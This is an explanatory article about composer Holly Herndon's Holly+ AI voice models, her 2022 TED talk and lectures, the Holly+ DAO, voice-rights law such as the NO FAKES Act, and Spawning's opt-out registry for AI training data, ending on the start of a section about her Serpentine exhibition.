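# Holly Herndon's TED talk and public lectures on AI and the future of artists' voices

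## The 2022 TED talk and how Holly+ works

Holly Herndon (born 1980) is an American composer and singer who lives in Berlin. Much of her work since 2021 concerns Holly+, a family of AI models of her singing voice that other people may use to sing as her. She demonstrated it in a nine-minute TED talk in 2022. In lectures and interviews before and since, many of them with her partner and collaborator Mat Dryhurst, she has argued that artists should decide how AI uses their voices and data. Some of the disagreement with her concerns fairly technical matters, such as whether a model copies a singer or imitates one, and how much of the result comes from the person at the microphone.

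### From church choirs to Spawn

Herndon sang in church and in choirs in East Tennessee before she came to electronic music, according to Scientific American's *This musician built an AI clone of her voice*. She earned a master's degree at Mills College in California and then a doctorate in composition at Stanford University, where, according to NPR (2022), she worked with the Center for Computer Research in Music and Acoustics.

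Some years before she worked with AI, Herndon already wanted to get past the limits of her own voice, and she used computers to do it. In Red Bull Music Academy's *Holly Herndon*, a lecture from Tokyo in 2014, she played a piece from her Mills years in which she processed a vocal ensemble live and moved the singers' voices around the hall through four channels. Soon after that piece, she wrote "Dilato", in which she made a professional vocalist's voice seem to expand and contract as he sang. She also used her own voice as a control signal, and told NPR that she could sing into a microphone and shake an auditorium with a deep bass tied to her singing.

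Herndon began experimenting with machine learning in 2015 or 2016 (she has given both dates). Machine learning builds a program from examples, called training data, instead of hand-written rules. Training data can be recordings, images or texts. A voice model is a machine-learning system that learns from recordings of a person and can then produce new sound in that person's voice. It mainly imitates timbre, or tone colour, which lets a listener tell a flute from a violin, or one singer from another, when both hold the same note at the same volume.

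Spawn was Herndon's first well-known voice model. She developed it with Dryhurst and the programmer Jules LaPlace during the two and a half years of work on *PROTO*, her May 2019 album. AI music at the time often relied on MIDI, a format that stores which notes to play and when but contains no sound. A program would study a composer's notes and generate more in the same style. In Now Then's *Holly Herndon Coding the Voice of the Future*, Herndon said she found this uninteresting because it kept recreating what had come before. She trained Spawn on audio instead, using her own reading and singing, her vocal ensemble and occasionally a larger choir. Audiences also contributed. NVIDIA's *Holly Herndon* describes *Deep Belief*, a March 2019 event at the Martin Gropius Bau in Berlin where performers led the public through sung and spoken exercises to train the model.

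The track "Godmother" shows roughly how Spawn worked and how rough it was. Herndon fed Spawn a percussion-heavy composition by the Chicago producer Jlin. The model had only her voice as material, so it rebuilt the drum hits from vocal sounds, producing something like beatboxing with a lot of squawks and beeps around it. The training data contained no beatboxing, as she explained in a panel talk reported in Goethe-Institut's *I see machine learning along a continuum*.

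### The talk

Herndon gave the talk at TED2022 in Vancouver in April 2022. TED released the recording, *What if you could sing in your favorite musician's voice?* (2022), on 7 September.

The talk began with a song in Catalan, in what sounded like Herndon's voice. "That was my voice. But that wasn't me singing," she said on NPR's *TED Radio Hour*. A model of her voice had read the song from a score. The song was "El Cant de la Sibil·la" in an arrangement by the Catalan singer Maria Arnal, according to Glasp's *What if You Could Sing in Your Favorite Musician's Voice?* (2025), a machine-made summary of the talk.

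The radio programme then played Holly+ singing "Mack the Knife" in German and "Bésame mucho" in Spanish. Its host, Manoush Zomorodi, pointed out that Herndon does not speak Spanish and had never sung these songs. Herndon does speak German, so the Spanish song is better evidence that Holly+ can sing in languages she doesn't speak. Zomorodi added that Holly+ can sing in any language and any vocal range, but examples in three languages do not establish that.

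Herndon then explained timbre transfer, which keeps the melody and timing of one sound but gives it the tone colour of another. The model learns the timbre of her voice and applies it to someone else's performance. The Catalan song used a different process, which started from only notes and words, with no performance to transform. Glasp's summary conflates the two.

She then turned to spawning, the word she and Dryhurst use for making new work with a model trained on earlier work, and contrasted it with sampling. A producer who samples a singer copies part of a recording and uses it somewhere new, so in principle someone can trace the sample to the exact second it came from. A spawned phrase cannot be traced this way, because the model has learned the features of the voice and generates sound that the singer never made. In an interview with the online publication New Suns, Herndon said that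 this lets a person "produce infinite songs with that voice", whereas a sampler can only change what surrounds an existing recording.

Herndon treats spawning and sampling as related. Both make new works from old ones, and in a post quoted in HOLO's *Holly Herndon Demoes AI Voice Transfer* (2021) she called spawning "21st century sampling, with big implications". She had described one of those implications in The FADER's *Holly Herndon on the power of machine learning* (2021), saying that film and samples can bring back the dead to repeat something they once did, but a model can give them entirely new phrases, including ones they would not have approved of.

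Herndon had put versions of Holly+ online for free, hoping this would benefit both her and the people who used them. She kept a say through the Holly+ DAO, a group of token holders who vote on which works count as official. She calls performing as another person with that person's permission "identity play," a pun on IP, or intellectual property. She then asked the audience "who would you like to perform through?" and whether they could imagine someone else performing as them.

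Herndon brought on the musician Pher, who held a microphone in each hand. One amplified his natural voice, and the other fed a live version of Holly+, which turned his singing into Herndon's voice. He vocalised and then sang his song "Murky", switching between the microphones and sometimes using both at once. Herndon stood next to him with her mouth shut. Zomorodi called the effect surreal and "kind of disturbing". Some singers told Herndon afterwards that they worried about control of their own voices.

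The second microphone made this a better demonstration. The audience could hear the same singer perform the same song with and without the conversion, which showed what the model contributed. But the demonstration involved only one capable singer and one song, so it doesn't show how well the system would work with a bad singer or in a noisy room.

### Three instruments under one name

Holly+ has always been more than one program. Ars Electronica's *STARTS Prize Exhibition* lists an instrument that converts uploaded audio, another that sings from uploaded scores, and a third that lets people perform in Herndon's voice in real time.

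The upload website opened on 14 July 2021, the day The FADER published *Holly Herndon announces new voice instrument and “digital twin” Holly+* (2021). Never Before Heard Sounds, a New York company run by Chris Deaner and Yotam Mann, made the site. Herndon had been asking on social media for help with a public voice model when Mann, who was already working on the same problem, sent her one of her own videos with the sound turned into an orchestral passage.

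Using the site took no skill. A visitor uploaded an audio file of up to five minutes, a neural network rebuilt the sound with Herndon's timbre, and the visitor could download the result a few minutes later. A neural network is a large set of simple calculations whose settings are adjusted during training until the output comes close to the target. VICE's *Holly Herndon Deepfaked Herself Into a ‘Digital Twin’* reported 1,000 conversions within an hour, by Herndon's count.

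Herndon was impressed that the file could be polyphonic, a full track with many notes at once. She told The FADER that most people in the field were still converting single melodic lines. Listeners were unlikely to mistake the output for her. She described it as scratchy, and a composer at Edinburgh College of Art who ran recordings from the 1860s through the site called the tool "a warped and uncanny soundalike" of her singing. Herndon said the roughness made it easier to let anyone use the voice freely, and that a more natural likeness would raise new questions about how to treat it. Her early statements about openness should be read with this in mind, since she made them about a fairly poor copy of her voice.

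The score instrument needs only notes and words, with no audio from the user. A system of this kind splits the words into phonemes, the smallest units of speech sound ("ship" has three), gives each phoneme the pitch and length in the score, and generates the voice for each one and the transitions between them. Ars Electronica credits the instruments jointly to Never Before Heard Sounds, the Barcelona company Voctro Labs, and Herndon and Dryhurst's studio, and does not credit this one separately.

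In the recording sessions Herndon described to NPR, she spent hours singing nearly nonsensical phrases from the TIMIT scripts, which speech researchers wrote to cover all the phonemes of English. She half remembered one about a quick beige fox. "Beige" ends in a consonant that is rare in English, and an ordinary set of song recordings might well lack such sounds. Without an example in the training data, the model would have to estimate how her voice makes that consonant.

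Those English sounds are then used to sing in other languages, though Herndon said only that they are "mapped" onto them. This can largely work because languages share sounds. Every sound in the words "Bésame mucho" has a close equivalent in English. The rolled r of Spanish and the ch of German "ich" do not, so a system must either substitute the nearest sound it has or draw on recordings of other people. A multilingual model built this way will therefore tend to sing with some foreign accent, although three songs on a stage are little evidence for judging it.

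Voctro Labs made the live version that Pher used. It does the same job as the website, but converting a voice live is much harder. A program that converts a file can use the whole recording and take minutes, while a live system has to process the singing in tiny slices, working out the pitch, loudness and speech sound of each one and producing a matching slice in the other voice before the singer notices a delay. *Low-Latency Real-Time Voice Conversion on CPU* (Sadov, Hutter and Near, 2023) describes a system, built soon after the talk, that turned any speaker's voice into one fixed voice in under 20 milliseconds on an ordinary computer's processor.

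Herndon first showed the live version at the Sónar festival in Barcelona in autumn 2021, half a year before TED. XLR8R's *Web3 Wrap* describes a combined lecture and performance in which Maria Arnal and the Catalan group Tarta Relena sang through Holly+, followed by Dryhurst. Ars Electronica calls it the first performance of live machine learning "identity play," a term Herndon had coined.

### What happens to a baritone's phrase

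Suppose a baritone with a Scottish accent sings three words into the live version. He starts on a low A, at 110 vibrations per second, and climbs to the E above it, at 165. He comes in a little late on the second word and gets louder during the third.

Each note he sings contains many frequencies. A note at 110 Hz also has frequencies at 220, 330, 440 and so on. His throat and mouth strengthen some of these and weaken others. That pattern and the noise of his breath are most of what makes him sound like himself.

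The system keeps his tune and his words. It also keeps the late entry, the swell and the Scottish accent, because these are all part of the performance. It replaces the pattern of strong and weak frequencies with the one it learned from Herndon.

The system can also leave the pitch alone or change it. If it leaves the pitch alone, the listener hears Herndon's tone colour at 110 vibrations per second, which is lower than most women sing. On the radio, Herndon gave the example of a baritone who would like to know what it is like to sing as a soprano, and for that the system also has to transpose. Moving up two octaves multiplies every frequency by four, so the A goes to 440 and the E to 660. The ratio between the two notes is still three to two, so listeners recognise the same tune.

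When Dryhurst, who is British, tested the live model, Herndon heard her own voice with a British accent. She told Scientific American that it was so uncanny she had to leave the room. She described the model to Art Basel as "a kind of timbre footprint" of her voice, which is about right, because it reproduced her timbre but not her phrasing or accent.

The 2021 website would keep the baritone's tune and timing but probably lose many of the words, because at its launch Herndon described speech as something for later versions. With the score instrument, he would not need to sing. Someone would type in his notes and words, and his late entry and swell would be lost unless that person added them.

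Herndon has said that other uses of the technology are more interesting than straightforward imitation. On *PROTO* and the 2015 album *Platform*, she tried to make her voice resemble a bird at the top of its range and a garbage truck at the bottom. She expects such hybrids to matter more than copies of individual singers.

### From Spawn to 2026

About five years passed between Spawn and the TED talk. Around 2017, the results were squawks and accidental beatboxing, and most of the field worked with one note at a time. In July 2021, Holly+ could turn a full track into a scratchy new one. Herndon guessed then that a much better version might exist within a year, and told Dazed that such voices would soon be "barely distinguishable" from real ones. In August 2022, Zomorodi told her NPR listeners that Holly+ produced remarkably lifelike songs. Herndon's guess about timing was good, although Zomorodi's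 comment is one person's impression and not a listening test. Herndon is more cautious about live performance, which she told Scientific American would take another five to ten years to become seamless.

Cloning a speaking voice in 2026 no longer takes hours of recording or a specialist company. *RT-VC* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that converts speech live into the voice of a person it has never trained on. The University of California's *Realtime Transformation Of Voice Identity And Style* describes a Berkeley system that changes accent and emotion along with timbre, so today Dryhurst could change his accent too. Both systems deal with speech, and singing makes greater demands on pitch.

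### Main lectures and public conversations

- **2014, Tokyo:** a Red Bull Music Academy lecture on self-sampling and the laptop as an instrument.
- **September 2020:** a Goethe-Institut panel on music and AI, where she explained Spawn.
- **April 2021:** the panel "Deep Time & Intelligence" at MIT.
- **Autumn 2021, Barcelona:** the Sónar lecture and performance with the live Holly+.
- **April 2022, Vancouver:** the TED talk.
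- **2022:** an Ars Electronica talk with audience questions, on Holly+ and identity play.
- **2024, Munich:** "Infinite AI", a conversation with the curator Hans Ulrich Obrist and Dryhurst at the DLD conference.
- **Between 2024 and 2026:** a published conversation about creativity with Laura Herman of Adobe.

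## Whether singers should let others use their voices

The singers who spoke to Herndon after the TED talk wanted to know what it would mean for them if anyone could sing with their voice. On NPR she called this a worry about the "sovereignty" of the voice, meaning singers' control over who may sound like them, and said people should take it very seriously. Her answer was that everyone should hold their own voice model and decide whether to publish it, license it or keep it to themselves. Many people who dislike AI voices could accept that, but they are less likely to agree that singers have good reasons to let others use their voices, or that a system based on permission alone would work.

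### Herndon's case

Herndon thinks a voice never belongs wholly to one person. People learn to speak by copying those around them, and singers pick up styles the same way. She told Dazed in 2021 that a voice is "kind of inherently communal", although each singer brings her own artistry to it. In New Suns' *A Q&A with Holly Herndon*, she described voices as a mixture of social influence, physiology and technique.

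The musicologist Ariana Phillips-Hutton (2025) reaches a similar view in *Finding, Having, Borrowing the Voice*, drawing on the philosopher Adriana Cavarero, who holds that a voice comes into being only among other voices. But Phillips-Hutton also observes that Herndon is marketing a distinctive sound, which matters to people because it is associated with an established artist.

The argument that voices are communal because people learn them from others supports less than it seems to. Children learn handwriting from their teachers, but that doesn't entitle the teachers to sign for them. If voices were common property, it would also be odd to let the singer alone decide who may use her voice, as Herndon wants. The argument works better against the idea that all imitation is theft, since every singer has imitated someone.

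Her second reason is practical. "Vocal deepfakes", or AI imitations of real people's voices, "are here to stay," she said in the launch statement that The Fader (2021) printed. She told Document Journal (2021) that protection for artists tends to arrive after a new medium has become popular. Her example was the "Amen Break", a six-second drum clip that became the most sampled piece of music. The drummer, Gregory Coleman, died homeless and never received royalties. Herndon wanted to work out terms for the use of voices before the same thing happened to singers.

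Herndon was right that nobody could stop people from making voice clones, which now takes a few seconds of audio and a small fee. But that doesn't mean nobody can control the clones' release. Anyone can copy a recording at home, yet copyright still affects which copies a streaming service will carry.

Herndon seems to care most about the artistic reason for sharing her voice, which is to see what identity play can produce. Ars Electronica made identity play a theme of her 2022 talk there. At the Helsinki Festival that year, Sam Fuller-Smith sang in her voice for an hour, with the musician Ryan Norris and the Philomela choir. Herndon described it to New Suns as a semi-autobiographical performance "as me" and found it touching. She also said the first Holly+ songs were works she would never have made.

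On the radio, Herndon imagined Beyoncé's fans making songs in homage to the singer. Manoush Zomorodi replied that Beyoncé might object if fans wrote their own music, used her voice and sold the result. Herndon said Beyoncé might well object, and that the decision should be "entirely up to her", not her label or publisher.

A case from 1989 shows why Herndon singles out the label. The Italian group Black Box sampled the disco singer Loleatta Holloway on "Ride on Time" without credit, and had a model lip-synch to her voice in the video. Phillips-Hutton recounts that the copyright holders eventually gave permission, but Holloway never got a credit, and the group re-released the track with another singer. Permission for the sample was up to the recording's owners, whereas under Herndon's rule only Holloway could have approved an AI model of her voice.

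### Official works and bootlegs

The Holly+ DAO is Herndon's attempt to let people use her voice freely while keeping some control over what counts as hers. At launch, according to Vice, people could release their Holly+ creations but needed permission to use them commercially. The Holly+ auction site had looser terms. Makers who submitted a work could still put it on an album or a streaming service, and they didn't have to credit Holly+.

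To make a work official, its maker submitted it to the DAO for a vote. The DAO then turned each approved work into an NFT, a unique token on a public ledger called a blockchain, and auctioned it. Members were supposed to favour creative uses and, as Resident Advisor (2021) reported, works that would "contribute to the value of the voice."

Dryhurst told Dazed that anyone who heard Holly+ say something strange could check whether the DAO had approved it or whether it was "just like a bootleg". The summary of Herndon's talk in Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of Digital Identities* makes the same point about offensive works. The idea is quite clever because fakes get harder to chase as they multiply, but they don't make a list of genuine works any longer.

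The list only works if people look at it, and someone who hears a clip on a phone probably won't. It also doesn't help a singer who loses work to a clone, or one who is humiliated by a fake that everybody knows is fake. Herndon told Zora Zine that deepfakes can be "super harmful" and offered authentication as a way to deal with some of that harm.

The auction terms were generous to makers, who received 50% of the profit from their work. The DAO treasury received 40% and Herndon 10%. If the buyer later resold the work, a 10% royalty on the resale price was divided in the same proportions.

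According to the auction terms and Dryhurst's account to Dazed, the whole 40% would go into a treasury to pay for new tools. Resident Advisor reported instead that members would divide the 40% among themselves, and Herndon's launch post mentioned sharing profit with members as well as with a treasury.

It is unclear how much money any of this produced. Before the first auction, Herndon wrote that the DAO might approve 1,000 works or only five, depending on quality. About two years after the launch, she told New Suns that she was "really happy with the first experiment" and that time would tell whether the structure was the right one. Neither she nor Dryhurst appears to have published how many works were approved or sold, and it is unclear whether the DAO is still active.

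### How much the DAO decides

*Caring Trouble and Musical AI* (Cotton and Tatar, 2023) is the most detailed scholarly criticism of Holly+. The two researchers, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, used a method from the feminist theorist Donna Haraway to map twelve aspects of the project, including its labour, technology, politics and money. They then compared their findings with published principles for the ethical use of data. They used only public information, so their study is better evidence about the DAO's design than about how its members behaved.

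Cotton and Tatar's main objection is that the DAO did not decentralise much. Herndon and Never Before Heard Sounds had already chosen the training data, how the model worked and the terms of membership, which left members to judge finished works. Herndon also chose who got the voting tokens: collectors of her art, friends and family of the project, and artists selected to use the voice. Cotton and Tatar argue that this favoured people with money, connections or technical confidence.

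Herndon has a partial reply. She told New Suns that she had never met many of the members and that they could organise themselves if they liked, but she also said she had a veto that she might never use. Ars Electronica described her as having transferred the management of her digital voice to the DAO, which is too strong if she could overrule the DAO. The veto protects her sovereignty but weakens the claim of communal ownership, and it is hard to see how she could have had both in full.

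Cotton and Tatar also worry about what happens after Herndon's death. She preferred the DAO to an heir who might not know the standards of her work, but they ask how its members could judge what suits her a century from now, when nobody alive remembers her. They also ask whether members might approve something offensive because controversy sells. This second worry depends on members sharing the profits. If the money goes to a treasury for new tools, members have less to gain personally, although they might still like the attention.

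Cotton and Tatar could not find the model's code or a list of the DAO's members. This criticism seems fair, because people can hardly hold a group accountable for its votes without knowing who is in it. But they also credit Holly+ with putting the interests of the person behind the voice first and showing how consensual sharing might work.

### Singers who say no

Taylor Swift gave the best-known recent refusal in a *Hollywood Reporter* interview with Julia Roberts, published on 2 December 2026. *Taylor Swift Wants to Protect Her Music From AI* (Giella, 2026) quotes her as promising to do "whatever I need" to keep AI and other people from repurposing her music. Swift said artists had to protect their voices and "words we never said". She compared fighting fakes to whack-a-mole and asked for "guardrails and gatekeeping."

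Swift has spent years gaining control of her work, re-recording several albums and buying the master recordings of her first six in May 2025. In April 2026 she applied for trademarks on two clips of her voice and an image, according to *美国歌手泰勒·斯威夫特公开表达对AI担忧，引发网友讨论* (Ren, 2026), a Chinese report that cites CNN. A trademark protects a sign that identifies where a product comes from, so it is unclear how far a trademark on a short clip would cover a new sentence in the same voice.

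Herndon would have to reply that Swift can decide for herself whether others may use her voice, and on that they agree. They differ on how to deal with fakes. Herndon's approach suits an experimental musician who gains from strangers playing with her voice. Swift doesn't need the exposure, and a list of approved songs would not stop unapproved ones from misleading people.

In *Whose Voice Is Taylor Swift Protecting?*, the critic Jeffrey Anthony (2026) thinks Swift is defending a voice that software has already altered. He measured how many cents (hundredths of a semitone) singers' held notes were from the nearest note of the scale. Stevie Nicks's typical held note on "Dreams" was about 14 cents off in the first half of the song and 16 in the second. Swift's on "Opalite" was about 4 cents off in the first half and 3 in the second. He also found that more than half the held notes were within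 7 cents in 59 of 74 hits from 2010 to 2025, but in none of 147 hits from 1960 to 1996.

These figures are good evidence that pitch correction is now normal in pop, but they do little to weaken Swift's position. Correcting a note changes its pitch but leaves most of the timbre, which is what a voice model imitates. She also presumably agreed to the correction.

The singer Jorja Smith had a more direct complaint. Hussein Boon (2026) recounts in *When AI recreates the female voice, it also rewrites who gets heard* that she accused the producer Harrison Walker of using AI to clone her vocals for his single "I Run". Walker said he had used AI-assisted processing to transform "solely my voice", which describes the input but leaves open whose timbre, if any real person's, the system was imitating. At TED, Holly+ also took only Pher's voice as input and produced Herndon's. Smith's label said that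 Walker and his distributors seemed to enjoy the confusion.

Herndon's rule easily covers this case if the voice was Smith's, because nobody asked Smith. The rule is much less helpful if the voice was a blend that only resembled hers.

Boon, who teaches music at the University of Westminster, draws on Helen Reddington's 2018 research on male producers who used women singers to reach an audience while their own power stayed hidden. AI lets a man use a female voice without a woman present. Oliver McCann, who says he has no musical talent, makes songs with a female persona, and the producer Timbaland has invented a pink-haired singer called TaTa. Boon asks whether such work widens artistic possibility or lets men control a form of femininity that can't object.

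Boon mentions Holly+ as an example of a woman working with the technology on her own terms, and Pher sang as Herndon because she invited him to. But consent does not settle Boon's question, because when the woman is invented, nobody exists who could give it. Herndon hopes people will build new identities from pieces of other people and things, and TaTa is arguably one such identity. Boon relies on a handful of examples and does not count how often men use female voices or women use male ones. He also mentions the electronic composer Suzanne Ciani, who created a male persona called Steve for herself decades ago.

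### What the law protects

Copyright covers particular works that somebody has fixed in a form such as a recording or a score. A voice is what a singer uses to make those works, and most of the sounds it could produce she will never sing. In the United States, copyright in a recording covers the recorded sounds themselves. A producer who samples them normally needs permission, but a second singer who imitates them from scratch does not infringe that copyright. A spawned phrase is closer to the imitation. (Whether a company may train a model on the recordings is a separate question.)

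Singers have therefore relied on the right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their identity. In a 1988 case, Bette Midler objected to a Ford advertisement in which another singer imitated her. Phillips-Hutton quotes the court's view that "to impersonate her voice is to pirate her identity." The ruling concerned artists renowned for their voices, so it helps an unknown session singer less.

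Some states have gone further. Tennessee's ELVIS Act extended the state's likeness protections to voices in 2024. California passed two laws that year, one limiting contracts that let a digital replica replace a performer's work and one covering replicas of dead performers. Federal law still provides no general right. Novika Ishar, an entertainment lawyer, told Giella that until Congress acts, protection "depends on whether you have a union, a label or a lawyer."

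The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in May, would give every individual the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or likeness. The right would last for up to 70 years after death if the holder keeps renewing it. A person could sue anyone who published an unauthorised replica or distributed a tool designed mainly to make them.

That version would give Herndon much of what she wants. A singer could not transfer the right during her lifetime. She could license it for up to ten years at a time, in a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, though union agreements on replicas could set other terms. But the licence could be exclusive, and its holder could authorise uses, so a label might still control a singer's voice for a decade.

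The bill is an awkward fit for Holly+. It calls for a signed licence with a specific description of uses, and an open invitation to make anything may not qualify. It also covers only "highly realistic" replicas, so it would probably exclude the scratchy output of the 2021 website but might well include the live version.

The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved an amended version of the bill in June. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas voted for it in committee but blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). He blocked it again on 17 November. He objected that it might apply to satire and political speech. A summary from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office lists exclusions for protected speech and a procedure for contesting takedowns. It also says the bill would override future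 state laws on replicas, whereas Ishar wants a national minimum that states can exceed.

### As common as sampling?

Herndon told New Suns around 2023 that it would "soon be very common to assume the identity of others", as common as using a sample, provided that people established etiquette and consent.

The Canadian musician Grimes made a similar offer in 2023. She released a clone of her voice through a service called Elf.Tech and proposed to split royalties equally with anyone who made a commercially successful song with it. Herndon would take only 10% of the profit on an auctioned work. Grimes's offer is also much simpler because it involves no votes or tokens.

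Few well-known singers seem to have followed Herndon and Grimes in letting others use their voices. Phillips-Hutton in 2025 and Boon in 2026 both used the two as their examples of such artists, which is weak evidence that few others had joined them. Nobody appears to have counted how often musicians borrow a voice with permission, while sampling is an everyday technique. From what is known, Herndon's forecast has not come true for identity play as she uses the term. AI voices have spread, but many belong to invented characters such as TaTa, and some singers say that others are taking their voices without asking.

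Consent has made more progress in contracts. A 2026 agreement with the American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, requires consent and payment for digital replicas. Ishar told Giella that record labels, which used to sue AI companies, now sell them licences on opt-in terms. She did not say whether the singer or the label opts in, the question that matters most to Herndon.

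## Whether artists can govern the data that trains AI

Control over a voice also depends on who may use the recordings that train a model of it, and Herndon's position on this has changed. In 2022 she was building tools that let artists refuse to have their work used for training. By 2024 she wanted a market that would pay artists who agreed, and since 2025 she has mostly favoured giving the material to everyone.

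### "All media is training data"

Herndon and Dryhurst used this phrase as the title of a 2024 book of essays and interviews. In The Ezra Klein Show's *‘Artificial Intelligence?’ No, Collective Intelligence* (2024), Herndon explained that anything captured in machine-readable form may end up in a training set.

At the DLD conference in Munich that year, Dryhurst said that training data had so far been incidental, because people made songs and pictures for other reasons and somebody later fed them to a machine. He proposed making the data on purpose, as part of making the model. In Art Basel's published version of the conversation, Herndon compared the data to children sent into the future, because it would train models for decades. In Switzerland in 2025, Dryhurst similarly advised artists to "stop reacting to technology and start shaping it," according to Engadin Art Talks' *Holly Herndon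 and Mat Dryhurst*.

The phrase is about right as a description of what is technically possible. It doesn't settle what anyone is allowed to do, and a company that wanted to take everything could use it as easily as an artist could.

One of their attempts to shape the data was *xhairymutantx*, made for the 2024 Whitney Biennial in New York. Image models had learned from online photographs to depict Herndon mostly by her red hair. She and Dryhurst built an image generator that gives long copper hair to anything, even a house, and let the public make pictures with it. Klein suggested that the museum's standing might lead companies to train on these images. Herndon told Adobe that the pictures had "flooded the Internet", but nobody appears to have tested whether later models depict her differently. Only people who are already fairly well known can use this method, because a model needs enough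 pictures of someone before it can depict them.

### Data manners

Herndon uses the term "data manners" for an etiquette of training AI on other people's work. She told Adobe her version of the golden rule, "Treat someone as you would like to be trained on." When she started, nobody had told her not to train on other people's music, but doing so felt wrong to her.

On Klein's programme, Herndon placed herself in a "sexy middle ground" between people who want everything open and people who want strict control of intellectual property. She thinks people should be free to experiment and artists should get paid. Part of her reasoning is that sampling copies a recording, whereas training does not. This is roughly true of a model's output, but a developer normally has to download a copy of each file to train on it, and much of the legal argument is about those copies.

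Manners also work best among people who know each other, because a musician who takes a friend's recordings without asking may lose the friend. A company that downloads billions of files from strangers faces little such risk. Spawning, an organisation that Herndon and Dryhurst founded in 2022 with Jordan Meyer and Patrick Hoepner, tried to build the practice of asking first into software.

### How Spawning's tools work

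Spawning started with images. LAION-5B, a dataset that many developers used, is essentially a table with more than five billion rows. Each row has a caption and a link to an image, rather than the image itself. To train a model, a developer runs a program that downloads each image from wherever it is stored.

An artist can't see her work in a table of links, so Spawning built Have I Been Trained, a website that searches the dataset and displays the pictures. If she finds her own work, she can opt it out, which adds its link to Spawning's Do Not Train Registry. She can also opt out a whole web domain. Developers who install Spawning's software check each link against the registry as they download and skip any that are listed.

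Websites could already use a small file called robots.txt to turn away crawlers, the programs that read web pages automatically. But Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* explains that crawlers read that file while somebody is compiling the dataset. The program that later downloads the images goes straight to each one and normally doesn't read the file. Many artists also post their work on sites whose robots.txt they can't edit.

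The registry also misses copies of a work whose links haven't been registered. If an illustrator's drawing is on her own site, a portfolio site and a fan's blog, and she finds and registers only two of the links, a developer can honour every entry in the registry and still train on her drawing. Spawning acknowledges this and says there is no effective way to opt a picture out everywhere at once.

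### Who honoured the opt-outs

Within months of Spawning's launch, Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, agreed to respect opt-outs when training version 3, according to VentureBeat's *Stability AI to honor artist opt out requests for Stable Diffusion 3*. TCAI, which campaigns for do-not-train rules, also lists Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, as having agreed to respect opt-outs. An outsider can't easily check whether Stability kept its promise, because a finished model contains no list of the images it was trained on. Google and Meta later began setting up their own opt-outs, and Spawning feared that artists would have to fill in a different form for every company.

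The registry had grown to cover about two billion links by October 2024, according to *Public Domain 12M*, a paper from Spawning (Meyer, Padgett and colleagues, 2024). The paper also cites a Hugging Face analysis which found that 25.4% of the links in CC3M, a common dataset of about three million images, were on the registry, so a developer who respected it would have lost about a quarter of the dataset.

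The tools have since fallen into poor shape. *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, an entry in an online catalogue of data licences, describes the public site as under maintenance and gives September 2025 as the date of its latest update. Spawning had also proposed ai.txt, a file that does for AI training what robots.txt does for crawlers. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a 2026 survey by the news industry's technical standards body, found it on 3 of about 500 publishers' sites. Some 38% of the publishers used robots.txt to block OpenAI's training crawler, so plenty of them wanted to refuse and chose the older file. (The survey covers publishers, and individual artists may behave differently.)

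Herndon has more or less conceded that artists can't govern training data on their own. She told Adobe that there had been many solutions, "but they require either government enforcement or widespread adoption." At least one of them, ai.txt, has not been widely adopted, so it would need government enforcement.

### Asking first

Some critics think opt-outs were the wrong idea from the start. AI as Normal Technology's *Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It’s not enough* reports that individual artists had registered only about 40,000 of the 80 million images then in the registry. Platforms and large companies such as ArtStation and Shutterstock had registered the rest in bulk.

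The essay also estimates the cost of the labour involved. If artists spent a minute opting out each of 100 million images, and their time was worth $15 an hour, their unpaid labour would be worth $25 million. That was about a quarter of all the money Stability had raised. The figure is probably too high for artists with their own websites, because opting out a whole domain is much quicker, but a domain opt-out doesn't cover work that other people have copied elsewhere.

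I think the more serious problem is what happens to people who do nothing.

Many artists don't know that developers train on their work. Under an opt-out rule, developers can treat these artists' silence as consent, while an opt-in rule would require them to get permission before using the work.

Klein had a different complaint. He thought his book was in a pirated collection that Meta had used for training, and he wanted to be paid rather than have the book removed. An opt-out only lets someone in his position remove their work.

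Herndon told Klein that developers should ideally have asked permission from the beginning. Since they hadn't, she wanted to make opt-outs standard first and then build a paid opt-in market. The order makes sense because few companies will pay for something they can take for free. Klein found her plan idealistic. People had put up with surveillance and hostile social media platforms that he would once have called untenable, and he expected them to put up with AI developers taking their data too.

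### Not asking at all

AI companies have argued that they don't need permission to train on artists' work. As Klein put their case to Herndon, every artist absorbs earlier work and turns it into something new. She learned from folk music, choral music and German techno without paying for a licence, and by this argument a model does the same thing.

Another argument, probably a better one, is practical. AI as Normal Technology sides with the artists but predicts that licensing all the images in a large training set would cost an enormous amount. Only the richest companies could pay, and Herndon has complained to Adobe that intellectual property sometimes protects the largest companies and excludes smaller organisations.

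The comparison with human learning is weaker than it looks, because a singer who has learned from a record can't serve millions of customers at once. The cost argument is harder to answer. It suggests that a strict opt-in law could leave a few large companies in control of AI, though it doesn't show that artists are owed nothing.

In the United States, the dispute is largely about fair use, a doctrine that courts apply case by case to allow some copying without permission. European law is closer to Herndon's middle ground. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, which covers AI training, unless the rightsholder has reserved that right in a machine-readable form. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) argued that this provision gave Spawning's opt-outs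 legal support.

Current opt-outs are fragmented and often "insufficiently effective in practice", according to a study for the European Commission described in Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*. The study's preferred option was an EU registry based on digital fingerprints, which are codes computed from a work's content. A fingerprint stays the same when somebody renames a file or converts it to another format, so the illustrator could register her drawing once and developers could recognise all three copies. The registry would not determine ownership or sell licences, and it is still a proposal.

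Britain considered a similar exception in December 2024. Respondents to the government's consultation objected that individuals could not opt out on every platform and for every copy, and the government has since shelved the plan.

### The Call

Opt-in, like opt-out, leaves each person to decide alone and gives them no say in what the model becomes. *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism and describes an attempt to let a group decide instead.

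*The Call*, Herndon and Dryhurst's exhibition at the Serpentine gallery in London, opened in October 2024 and included a data trust, an arrangement in which a body manages data for the people who contributed it. According to The Art Newspaper (2024), the exhibition would test a recommendation that cultural organisations experiment with such trusts.

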